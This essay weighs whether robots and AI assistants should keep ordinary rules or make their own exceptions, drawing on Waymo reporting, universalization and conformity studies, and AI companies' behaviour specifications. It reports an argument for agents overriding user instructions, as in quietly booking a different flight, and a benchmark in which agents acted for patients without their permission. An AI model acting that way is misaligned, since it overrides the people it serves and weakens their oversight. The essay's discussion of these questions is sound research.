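A machine that never breaks a rule can also do harm. If a car doesn't cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry, everyone behind it has to wait. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says that overly passive cars become disruptive and that making Waymo's cars "confidently assertive" was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. An extract published by Human Progress describes a passenger whose robotaxi once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks the cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

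Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change a bizarre move that weakens the main argument for self-driving cars, which is safety. A year later, Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, called for clear rules even in unusual situations, rather than leaving them to the car's judgment.

Assertive driving isn't necessarily unlawful, so the Waymo case is only partial evidence for letting machines break rules. The Wall Street Journal describes a pedestrian who was startled when a robotaxi accelerated as soon as he had passed its front, which is rude but may be legal. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports a less clearly legal case, in which the engineering professor William Riggs saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says assertiveness helps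 its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

Predictability can count for or against a deviation. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that other vehicles hit automated ones from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. Goodall thinks a likely reason is where and when automated vehicles stop at junctions, or stay stopped. A cautious car that waits where a human would go can therefore cause an accident. But Reed and colleagues also point out that people expect a self-driving car to stop at a red light, so one that sometimes doesn't is harder to predict.

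Rigid machines also refuse sensible exceptions. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who has to get to hospital. They argue that a person should be able to overrule a refusal based on legality, provided she understands that the act breaks a rule and accepts liability for it. The police create another kind of exception when they wave traffic through a red light. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo's cars have handled officers' instructions badly.

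Instructions to AI assistants raise the same problem. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) argues that software agents should be able to refuse, reinterpret or modify an instruction when following it would defeat what the user really wants. An assistant told to book the cheapest flight to a meeting would do better to book the second cheapest if the cheapest lands after the meeting ends, and this is clear without considering who might copy the assistant.

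Critics of rigid machines sometimes add that these machines teach people to follow rules without thinking. A boy who grows up among robots that wait at every empty crossing may come to believe that rules never have exceptions. This is possible, but critics can't consistently object to it if they also hold that people who copy robots are responsible for their own choices. On that view, a robot's owner is no more responsible for the boy who learns to wait too long than for the pedestrian who learns to cross on red.

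The drawbacks of obeying also have to be weighed against the mistakes a machine will make when it decides for itself. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks in which they acted for patients and sometimes needed permission first. The agents read the guide on when to get consent in 76% of runs, but they often broke the rule anyway, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. In seven of the hardest scenarios, agents achieved everything the task required in 52 runs, but none of those runs passed the strict test, which also covered permissions. Among runs that achieved the required outcomes, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for the others, so the agents weren't taking shortcuts.

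These agents overlooked rules rather than deciding to break them for a patient's benefit, so the results don't show how well they would judge a real exception. But an agent has to notice that a rule applies before it can judge whether to make an exception, and these agents often failed to act on a rule they had just read.

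## The case for keeping ordinary rules by default

A company that does not trust its machines to judge exceptions, and does not know how many people will copy them, could have them follow ordinary rules unless there is a strong reason not to. Its delivery robots would wait at a red light on an empty road whether it was noon with four people beside them or three in the morning with nobody around. The company would not have to estimate how many onlookers might follow the robots' example. Stone's character Polly also obeys the law unless there is a strong reason not to.

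Jackson and Williams defend a similar policy for talking robots, arguing that such robots influence people's norms. Another defence starts from the question "what if everyone felt free to do this?" and would hold even if nobody copied a machine.

### Robots as members of the moral community

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams note that people blame robots for wrongdoing much as they blame each other, and expect a robot that talks to understand social customs better than one that doesn't. Jackson and Williams call this the "Robots As Social and Moral Agents" hypothesis, after an older hypothesis about computers. It concerns only how people see robots, so it could be true even if no robot has feelings or a conscience.

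Communities make and change their moral norms as members follow them, pass them on and punish people who break them. If people see a talking robot as a member, its words and actions become part of that process. A robot that breaks a norm, or seems willing to, could weaken it much as a person would. Jackson and Williams conclude that talking robots must follow human moral norms and make clear that they intend to.

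Robots need to communicate clearly as well as behave well. The robot that asked whose phone to break seemed willing to break one. Refusing after it got an answer wouldn't undo that impression, because the listener might think it objected only to breaking that particular phone. Jackson and Williams found in experiments that such questions made a wrong act seem more acceptable. They suggest that the robot could instead ask whether the speaker really means it, refuse outright, or say that the request is wrong.

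A delivery robot that stops for a red light can set an example only if it looks as if it is waiting for the light. If it stops at an odd angle two metres from the kerb, people may think it has broken down.

The argument is weaker for a silent robot at a kerb than for a talking one. In their companion paper, Jackson and Williams acknowledge that they did not compare a robot with a person who said the same thing, so they can't tell whose influence is greater. They also accept that what is best for a person to say or do may not be best for a robot. Pedestrians might forgive a neighbour for crossing on red but expect a robot to wait, or the other way round.

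This defence depends on influence, as Shavell's and Hurd's arguments do, but Jackson and Williams draw a standing requirement from a general fact about robots, so nobody has to count the observers each time. If people ignored what robots do, the main reason left for the requirement would be one Jackson and Williams mention only briefly, that breaking moral norms is immoral anyway. That reason is enough to rule out breaking someone's phone, but it doesn't help much at an empty crossing, where people disagree about whether crossing is wrong at all.

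### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People often object to picking flowers in a public park by asking what would happen if everybody did it, although one missing flower hurts nobody. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this universalization, which means deciding whether an act is permissible by asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do it.

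The words "felt free to" matter because the result depends on how many people would act if they thought it was allowed. Levine and colleagues call these people the interested parties. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to. Suppose a lake can support up to seven people using a powerful new fishing hook. If three people want to use it, they can all feel free to. If ten want to, a general permission would ruin the fishing, so by this test none of them should use it, although one user would do no damage.

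Levine and colleagues call this a threshold problem, because nobody is worse off when a few people act and everybody is when many do. They write the test as an equation for the probability that a person will judge the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × [U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))

Here U(n) is the total welfare of the group when n people act, and nᵢ is the number of interested parties. U(0) − U(nᵢ) is what the group would lose if all of them acted. As that loss grows, approval becomes less likely. τ sets how strongly the loss affects the judgment, and β sets whether a person leans toward approval or disapproval when the loss is small.

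Someone who cares only about actual results would instead compare welfare given the number of people who actually act with welfare if one more person did. A forecast of imitation matters to that comparison because each imitator adds to the number who act. It doesn't affect the equation for universalization, which depends only on how many people would like to act.

### Condemning an act that nobody will copy

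To see whether people reason this way, Levine and colleagues told participants about John, one of 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. Up to two people could use a new hook without harm, but if more than seven did, the fish would be gone by the end of summer. John asked the others whether they wanted to use it. In one version, none did, because they had enough fish. In the other, all 19 wanted to, but each had decided not to because they were worried about the fish.

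In both versions of the fishing story, John knew that nobody else would use the hook, so his using it would do no harm. Yet 76% of participants approved when the others had no interest in doing the same, and only 44% approved when the others were interested. These figures come from 608 people and combine the fishing story with four similar ones about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. Expecting others to copy John can't explain the drop, because the researchers kept only participants who accepted that nobody else would act. This check and others excluded more than a third of the original thousand participants, so those who remained may have read more carefully than most people would.

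Participants might instead have taken the 19 refusals as a sign of a norm against the hook. In the scenario for a further experiment with 250 participants, everyone but John refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing and knew nothing about any danger to the fish. John's using the hook was approved by 51% of participants when more than five users would have wiped out the fish, and by 93% when any number could have used it safely. The others' attitude was the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference.

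People counted losses to others as well as to John. In one scenario, he ran a tour boat and wanted a motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He would have lost nothing if the fish died, but approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted the oil too.

In a study with children, researchers ruled out imitation even more explicitly. They told children about Jimmy, who wanted to take a rock from a path for his collection, and described him as completely alone so that the children wouldn't think his example might influence anyone. Children aged four to eleven were still more likely to say it was okay if no other child wanted a rock than if others did. But of the 180 who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 changed in the opposite one.

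Adults who universalize are also a minority. When participants judged John's act with six different numbers of interested people, 55% approved every time, 18% disapproved every time, and 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish would begin to suffer. More people accept the reasoning when they see it written down. In a separate study, 77% of responses to threshold problems endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why the act was wrong.

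Some of the disapproval may be about fairness rather than universalization. When 19 people hold back to save the fish, John benefits from their restraint. When Levine and colleagues asked participants why John was wrong in that version, 56% accepted unfairness as a reason and 86% accepted universalization. The experiment with no danger to the fish doesn't separate the two explanations, because John gains nothing from the others' restraint when there are enough fish for everyone.

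The four pedestrians at the kerb resemble the 19 holidaymakers if they all want to cross but have each decided to wait. If the robot crosses and nobody follows, someone who objects only to setting a bad example has no complaint, but someone who universalizes may still object. If every pedestrian and robot in the city treated crossing as acceptable whenever the road looked clear, drivers could no longer rely on a green light.

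The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, when universalizing permits an act that counting imitators rules out. Suppose a robot crosses because its sensors show that the road is clear. If every machine with such sensors did the same, perhaps nothing bad would happen. But the man behind the parked van, who has no such sensors, might copy the robot and step in front of a car.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how one describes the act. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how people get from one act to a general rule, since John's use of the hook fits both "everybody may use the hook" and "everybody named John may". A company that wanted its robots to cross could keep narrowing the description until it got the answer it wanted.

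This is a reason to settle the rule in advance and keep it. Levine and colleagues point out that a person who universalizes reaches a verdict and also a rule, such as "don't use the hooks", which they can apply again without repeating the reasoning. A company could likewise reason once about red lights and reuse the rule. But the researchers' experiments show only how some people judge, and can't establish that a company ought to judge that way.

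### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their assistants

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They grant that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but point out that rules also miss cases and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

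They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule when doing so does no good. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. Training a model to keep every minor rule could carry the same risk.

Anthropic, however, wants Claude to be stricter about white lies than ordinary people are. Many people think it is fine to say they love a gift they dislike, but Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to tell even that kind of lie. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation could damage trust in it everywhere. They also want Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, since nudging so many users at once could affect society far more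 than one person could, and could make people's opinions more alike.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to think of its responses as policies more than as individual choices. It should imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and pick the best response to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can answer. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

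The 1,000 users stand for people who might really send the message, and the question is how Claude's answer would affect them and anyone they might harm. Universalization is similar, but it means imagining that everyone else felt free to act as John does, even when they won't.

None of these passages is about people imitating Claude. The ones on scale are about trust and what users come to believe, and the one on policies is about what users do with an answer. Askell and colleagues mention jaywalking as a minor crime that harms only the person who does it, and want Claude to be careful when helping with such things. Their description leaves out onlookers who might copy the jaywalker. Much like the autonomy doctrine, they also treat harm Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice.

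The word "default" also has a narrower meaning. A default behaviour is what Claude does when nobody has told it otherwise, such as answering in the user's language. Users and the businesses that build products on Claude can change many defaults without showing that an ordinary rule deserves an exception.

OpenAI comes closer to asking for conventional behaviour as such. On 29 October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default about following relevant social norms.

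In OpenAI's account, following social and professional norms is part of acting with care, along with attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. These reasons concern the people a model serves or affects, and copying isn't one of them. OpenAI also wants models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. One could argue that these consequences include people copying the model, but that goes beyond OpenAI's position.

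OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs. By that standard, an assistant told to book the cheapest flight should point out that the flight lands after the meeting ends, rather than quietly book another. Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, but he describes the Spec's guidelines as weak defaults that a model can set aside even without an explicit instruction.

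In an explanation of its approach written before the revision, OpenAI says why it has models follow instructions even when some people dislike the result in a particular case. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Similarly, a delivery company that decides which red lights its robots may ignore is setting part of a city's traffic policy without being asked.

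### Bad rules and argued exceptions

A machine that keeps ordinary rules by default will keep bad ones too. Suppose workmen leave a "no pedestrians" sign on a pavement for six months after they finish. People soon walk past it, while every delivery robot takes the long way round. When people ignore a useless rule, they create some pressure to remove it, and a city full of obedient machines would relieve that pressure. Jackson and Williams admit in a footnote that whether a norm is desirable may be a matter of opinion, and advise great caution before giving a robot any single moral framework. So even if robots can strengthen norms, somebody still has to decide which norms they should strengthen.

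The term "ordinary rule" is also unclear when law and custom differ. Most of the Hamburg cyclists ran the red light when no child was there, so a machine that followed local practice would have too. Jackson and Williams write about moral norms and OpenAI about social ones, and neither is the same as the law. Someone who wants the robot to wait at a red light on an empty street needs its default to be the written rule, or at least what people approve of, rather than what most people do.

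The usual reply to the charge of entrenchment is that a default allows exceptions if someone argues for them. The company could show the city how many hours its robots spend at empty crossings at night and ask for permission to cross. If the city agreed, crossing would no longer break a rule, and officials who know the junction's accident record would have had a say. The company could also report the forgotten sign. This reply works only if someone at the city reads such reports and acts on them.

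A default also leaves room for pro-social rule breaking, such as when a robot moves onto the edge of the road to let a wheelchair user pass. But if the robot decides for itself when a reason is strong enough, the policy starts to resemble case-by-case judgment. If people must approve every exception beforehand, the robot will block the pavement whenever nobody foresaw that a wheelchair user would need to pass. A workable compromise would let the robot break a rule without prior approval when someone would otherwise be hurt or stuck, and have a person review each case afterwards.

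## Whether children and adults conform to robots

The case for counting the people who copy a robot depends on whether people copy robots at all. If adults copy them as much as children do, there is little reason to restrain robots only in front of children.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from a task that tests whether people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong, not whether they will break a rule. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s, and more recently roboticists have run it with robots as the group.

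### The line-judgement task

The psychologist Solomon Asch published the first version of this conformity experiment in 1951. A participant joins a group of confederates, who pose as fellow volunteers but follow the experimenter's script. Everyone looks at a line and says aloud which of three other lines is the same length, and the participant answers last or nearly last. The confederates give the right answer in six of the 18 rounds and all give the same wrong answer in the other 12, which are called critical trials.

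People who do the task alone almost never get it wrong. With the confederates present, Asch's participants went along with the wrong answer in about a third of the critical trials. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure as 32%, and *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 37%. About a quarter of the participants never conformed. Those who did could usually see which line was right, so most of them were probably trying to fit in, which is called normative conformity.

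Asch and later researchers varied the experiment to see what affected conformity. People conform much less if just one other person disagrees with the majority, even when that person's answer is also wrong. They also tend to resist the majority if they can write their answers down privately. They conform more when the lines are closer in length, but adding confederates beyond three or four makes little difference. Conformity has also declined since the 1950s, according to a review of 133 replications that Vollmer and colleagues cite, so it is safer to compare people who sat with robots to a control group in the same study than to Asch's students.

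### Three small robots in Plymouth

Vollmer and colleagues randomly assigned 60 adults, aged 18 to 69, to three groups of 20. Participants in the first group judged the lines alone, those in the second sat with three human confederates, and those in the third sat with three Naos, humanoid robots 58 centimetres tall. The experimenter called the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop and made eye contact with each one while explaining the task. The robots blinked, moved their fingers and spoke in different voices. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure.

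Adults who sat with human confederates made more mistakes than adults who worked alone, but only on the critical trials, where 83% of their mistakes matched the confederates' answer. Adults who sat with robots did no worse than those who worked alone and may have done slightly better, though that difference could easily be chance.

This result fits poorly with the "computers as social actors" hypothesis, which was meant to apply to everybody. Vollmer and colleagues suggest amending it to say that adults may treat machines socially in some tasks but can resist pressure from machines in a way they can't from people. That is consistent with the results, but only 20 adults faced the robots, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

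The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, telling them it was an eye test. On the critical trials, where the robots gave wrong answers, the 21 children who worked alone did better than the 22 who sat with the robots. On the trials where the robots were right, the children with robots did no worse than those alone, and perhaps slightly better. If the robots had only distracted the children, scores should have dropped on both kinds of trial.

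Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* reports that children scored 87% when tested alone and 75% when tested with the robots. When children tested with the robots made mistakes on critical trials, 74% of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. If the children had been guessing between the two wrong lines, about half of the mistakes would have matched.

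The 74% is the share of the children's mistakes that matched the robots' answers. Bower, who reported the study for Science News, wrote instead that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers, which would make them far more compliant than Asch's students. If the score of 75% refers to the critical trials, the children gave the robots' answer on fewer than one in five of them, and they would have made some of those mistakes without the robots. So the children also resisted most of the time, and the paper's title makes the contrast with adults sound greater than it was.

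The study also can't show whether children yield to robots more or less than to other children, because it had no group with child confederates. Such a group is hard to set up, since all but one of the children would have to act convincingly. Vollmer and colleagues didn't compare the children directly with the adults either. The two groups took part in separate experiments, with different settings and different explanations of the task.

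The adult experimenter, who had introduced the robots by name and treated them as fellow participants, may also have influenced the children. An eight-year-old might assume that an adult at school wouldn't bring in robots that give wrong answers. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that the robots would still have exerted pressure, and that robots outside the laboratory also have owners, whose influence they may pass on. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a delivery robot with a company's name on its side, but a company the child has never dealt with probably has less authority than an adult in the same room.

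Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that children of this age still suspend disbelief, as they do at a puppet show, and see a robot as a social character. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that size might matter, because children may see a small robot as on their own level. The researchers had tried to compensate for the robots' size by seating them on plastic boxes when testing adults. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Paul Harris, a psychologist Bower interviewed, wanted to know which of the robots' behaviours had swayed the children, and whether robots with better movements and voices would eventually sway adults too.

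### Adults who did follow robots

Two earlier experiments had also found that adults ignored robots in the line task. Brandstetter and colleagues used four Nao robots with different outfits and recorded human voices. Shiomi and Hagita used robots that coordinated their movements, looking at one another before they answered. Salomons and colleagues thought the robots in these experiments had failed to sway people because the right answer was too obvious. Someone who can see the right line and doesn't especially trust the robots has little reason to change her mind.

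They therefore designed a game without an obvious answer. Thirty adults played it with three Keepons, snowman-shaped robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the participant heard a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. Participants could then change their choice before learning the answer, and half of them first saw how many players had picked each drawing. In six of the 20 rounds, the software made all three robots pick the same drawing, a reasonable alternative to the participant's choice.

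Participants who could see the robots' choices switched to the robots' card in 29% of those rounds, while those who couldn't see them happened to switch to it in 6%. Two-thirds of the first group did so at least once.

Participants seem to have conformed mainly because they thought the robots might be right, which is called informational conformity. When Salomons and colleagues asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of the first group mentioned the robots' intelligence or how many robots agreed, and none mentioned peer pressure. For the word "control", all of them chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. Participants also lost trust quickly. Of those who followed the robots and then learned the robots were wrong, 56% never followed them again.

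Pressure may still have contributed. Participants who saw the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure than the others did, and those who felt more pressure switched more often. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a 63-participant follow-up by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, states in its subtitle that robots cause both normative and informational conformity.

The Keepons were about a quarter of the height of the Naos, so small size alone can't explain why adults resisted in Plymouth. The difference in the task seems more important, as newer work also suggests. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, asked 17 adults to choose which of two words better described a set of pictures. The researchers had picked sets that both words fitted about equally well. Two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces, then announced their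 choices, and participants could change their answers.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of cases when both robots disagreed with them, and they took longer to decide. They switched in 1% to 3% of cases when only one robot disagreed, and never when both agreed with them. Asch's participants also became much harder to sway once they had an ally. The researchers designed one robot to seem more aware of human values. Most participants noticed this, but participants didn't follow that robot more than the other. The study had no human partners for comparison, and all the participants were students or researchers from the building where it took place.

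Adults can even give a robot's answers more weight than a person's. Zonca and colleagues had 75 adults estimate lengths on a screen without telling them how accurate they were. After each estimate, participants saw an answer that supposedly came from another person, a humanoid robot called iCub or a computer, and could move their own estimate towards it. The same software generated all the answers. Participants moved further towards the robot's answers than towards those of the person or the computer, especially at the start. The human and robot groups came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways. This task also involved lengths, but participants relied on the robot when they had to estimate a length exactly and couldn't check the result.

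According to *Mind in the Machine* (2018), people in earlier studies conformed more when a task was difficult or when they thought their partner was good at it, and these factors mattered more than whether the partner was a human or a machine. Uncertainty doesn't explain everything, though, because adults still ignored the robots when Brandstetter and colleagues included lines that were hard to tell apart. People may also need some reason to think the robots could do better than they could themselves. One of the card players wrote that they had expected robots to be good at the game.

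Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, used Asch's line-judging task with a group in which the robot was in the minority. They argued that people are less likely to find themselves alone among several robots than in a group that includes one. Adults did conform, but the humans in the group may have supplied much of the pressure, so the result doesn't quite show that adults give in to robots.

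The effects of the robot's disagreement with the group are easier to attribute to the robot. When it disagreed by giving the correct answer, participants conformed less and got more answers right. A human dissenter had a similar but stronger effect. When the robot gave a wrong answer that differed from the group's, participants conformed less but were no more accurate.

A robot might influence the people at the kerb in the same way. Suppose the last man is waiting only because everyone else is. If the robot crosses, he may cross too because the others are no longer all waiting, even if the robot hasn't convinced him that crossing is safe or acceptable. Similarly, if everyone else crosses on red, a robot that waits might make it easier for a woman who would rather wait to do so.

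Robots have had mixed success in getting people to conform online. *Asch Meets HRI* (Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Elson and colleagues in which 119 people aged 19 to 24 judged lines in a simulated video call with seven Naos. About 52% didn't conform, compared with the 26% that Bernotat and colleagues give for Asch's experiment. Conformity dropped after the first half of the trials, much as it did among the card players who had seen the robots make mistakes.

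*Asch Meets HRI* is a plan for an experiment with industrial robot arms and has no results. The experiment would fill a gap, because nearly all the robots in these studies have faces and voices, and often names. A delivery robot is closer to an industrial arm than to robots like Snap, Crackle and Pop, and people may feel less pressure from it. They might also consider its sensors more competent than a toy.

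### From line lengths to red lights

Agreeing with a robot about the length of a line is different from copying it when it breaks a rule. In these experiments, giving the robots' answer broke no rule and could not hurt anyone. Some researchers have moved on to moral judgements, and *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that AI avatars can exert pressure there too, although giving a judgement is different from acting on it.

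Pedestrians who cross at a red light also save a minute, whereas Asch's participants gained nothing from choosing the wrong line except not standing out. A small nudge might therefore have more effect on the street than in the laboratory. But pedestrians also risk being hit by a car or getting a dirty look from a parent with a child, and either risk could cancel out the robot's influence.

The social situation also differs. In the line task, the participant has to announce her answer to robots that have just given theirs and may be looking at her, whereas a delivery robot doesn't wait to see what pedestrians decide. There is also usually only one delivery robot, while the robots that swayed the card players were unanimous and outnumbered each player three to one.

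A robot can also influence people without addressing them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* describes a study by Kaneko and colleagues in which participants watched a humanoid robot persuade another artificial agent. Their liking for the topic changed more than when the robot tried to persuade them directly. The paper also summarises work in which people's confidence in their own opinions changed after they watched two robots reach agreement. If the same happens on the street, a pedestrian might learn more from seeing one robot follow another across the road than from anything a robot says to her.

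Most of these results fit Deutsch and Gerard's expectation that people rely on others more when they are unsure, and this effect seems the most likely to carry over. The man behind the parked van is much like the card players. A woman with a clear view of the light and the road is more like the adults in Plymouth, who could see the right line and ignored the robots.

### Copying what a robot does

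Conformity experiments so far have tested answers rather than actions, but other studies have looked at whether children, including infants, imitate robots. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children aged two to 35 months, some of them on imitation. It found that young children can learn from robots only in some situations, and often understand a robot better when it responds to what they do. Most of the studies put one child with one robot in a laboratory. A delivery robot that passes a toddler without reacting to her lacks the responsiveness that helped most in these studies.

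*Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which children aged one to three imitated humans more often and more accurately than robots. It also cites a study of trust in which three-year-olds preferred a human play partner to a robot, while seven-year-olds tended to prefer the robot. If that shift is general, the children in Plymouth may have been at an age when robots are especially persuasive.

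Pusceddu and colleagues tested whether older children would copy a robot's odd movements. The 72 pupils, aged nine to 14, took part in groups of four in a classroom in Bracciano, Italy. A Nao robot stood on a desk at the front and led a game in which everyone mimed four actions. It waved and pretended to drive in the usual way. But it celebrated by slowly raising one arm and saying "hurray" in a flat voice, and it pretended to fly by holding its arms out like a gliding plane, whereas most children would flap theirs.

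The pupils mimed each action before the robot showed them its own version. Everyone then performed all four actions to a well-known Italian dance song. When the researchers later asked the pupils whether they had imitated the robot during the song, 70% said yes, 22% said sometimes and 8% said no.

The video showed less copying than the pupils reported. During the song, pupils performed the two odd movements wholly or partly in the robot's way in 44% of cases. They had already done so in 22% of cases before they saw the robot's version, so the robot's example added about 22 percentage points. The pupils may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, particularly at school. They may also have been thinking of the ordinary movements, which they nearly always performed as the robot did. Or they may have taken the odd movements for mistakes and copied what they thought the robot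 was trying to do.

This is still real imitation, and the children already knew this kind of robot because they had been learning to program it. But the setting invited them to copy the robot, which doesn't happen when a child sees a delivery robot cross the road. The robot had explained the rules and was leading the game from the teacher's desk, and the pupils had nothing to lose by joining in.

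Other children seemed to influence pupils more than the robot did. In ten of the 18 groups, the same pupil moved first in at least three-quarters of the odd movements. The others copied the robot in 71% of cases when this pupil did, and in 25% when this pupil didn't. Nobody assigned pupils to copy or not to copy, so the friends may just have had similar tastes. Still, the figures suggest that a robot's influence on a group of children depends heavily on whether the child who usually moves first copies it.

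Children might also pick up ways of speaking. A girl who is used to giving a voice assistant orders without saying please could start talking to her brother in the same way. The habit would come from how she treats the assistant, so it could develop even if the assistant was always polite. The robot experiments don't measure this. They are also weak evidence about chatbots, which can hold an open conversation, while the Naos in Plymouth did little more than name a line. *Trust Me on This One*, which applies the idea of Asch's test to voice assistants, points out that people are more likely to deal with a voice assistant in daily life than with a robot with a body.

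### Whom children choose to copy

Children are choosy about which people they copy, which may limit the influence of a robot that behaves strangely. In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, Oláh and Király (2019) showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two women. One woman ate with a fork and cut paper with scissors. The other combed her hair with the fork and cut up a banana with the scissors. Each woman then built a tower, one with a double block for the middle section and the other with two single blocks.

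When the children got the blocks, 33 of them clearly followed one woman's method, and 26 of those copied the woman who had used the fork and scissors in the usual way. Another 12 children built the tower their own way. It made no difference whether the women had greeted the camera and looked into it, as a teacher might, or had just built the tower.

Both women were human, so the experiment doesn't show that children would apply the same test to a robot. If they did, a robot that generally behaved oddly would have little influence on them. This would fit the classroom study, in which pupils performed the robot's strange movements less than half the time. But children might still copy a robot that crosses on red. Combing one's hair with a fork is both improper and unusual, whereas many adults cross on red, and a child who has often seen them do it may not find it strange when a robot does.

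A child may also excuse a robot because she thinks the rules don't apply to it. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. The researchers introduced 36 preschoolers in Changsha, China, most of them five or six years old, to humans and robots that followed conventions or broke them. Some of the characters jumped a queue, for instance, or dropped litter. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards some of these characters, decided whether to divert it towards others, and rated their decision on a seven-point scale of faces.

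The children thought saving characters who had followed the conventions was much more appropriate than saving characters who had broken them. They gave an average rating of nearly 6 to diverting the vehicle from a rule-follower onto another rule-follower, but only about 2 to diverting it from a rule-breaker onto a rule-follower. These ratings were almost the same for humans and robots, so the children seem to have judged a robot that jumped the queue about as harshly as a person who did.

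A second study, with 38 other children, used characters who had hurt or protected people. The children rated saving a harmful human as more appropriate than saving a harmful robot, but they rated saving helpful humans and helpful robots similarly. The difference between the two studies wasn't statistically significant, so we can't yet conclude that children treat robots as equals under conventions but not under moral rules.

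Asking children whom they would save from a runaway vehicle measures their view of queue-jumping only indirectly, and it doesn't show whether they would jump the queue themselves. If children do apply conventions to robots, though, the effect of seeing a robot break one may depend on how well they know the rule. When a robot crosses on red, a child who knows that everyone should wait for green may decide that it is behaving badly and stay where she is, while a child who isn't sure may treat it as one more pedestrian and conclude that crossing is allowed.

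## Whether pedestrians follow a robot that breaks a rule

Very few researchers have tested whether people would follow a robot across the road on a red light. Psychologists have spent much longer studying how pedestrians follow each other, so this section starts with how strongly one person's example influences others.

### Pedestrians who follow other pedestrians

In an experiment Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton published in 1955, a confederate at a traffic signal either crossed against it or waited. Pedestrians broke the rule more often when he crossed than when he waited or wasn't there. More of them broke it when he crossed in a suit, tie and hat than when he crossed in dirty cotton trousers and a faded T-shirt.

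Gueguen and Pichot (2001), in *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule*, repeated the test on 2,883 pedestrians in a city with heavy traffic. They expected a shabbily dressed rule-breaker to discourage people from crossing and a smartly dressed one to encourage them. Violations were significantly more common when the confederate's clothes suggested high status than when they suggested low or middle status.

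Two strangers may step off the kerb together because both have seen the same gap in the traffic, without either copying the other. A confederate presumably crosses only when it is safe, which is also when other people would go. Comparing outfits gets around this problem because the gaps don't depend on whether he is wearing a tie.

The effect isn't always so clear. A similar test for a 1982 master's thesis, with a man and a woman as confederates, produced results too mixed to conclude that either the confederate's presence or the clothes made a difference. Farrar (1984), in *To Violate or Not to Violate*, observed 2,219 pedestrians and found more violations when a confederate broke the rule and fewer when a uniformed authority figure stood nearby. When both were present, the rate was no different from normal. A robot that crosses on red might likewise have little effect when a police officer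 is standing beside it.

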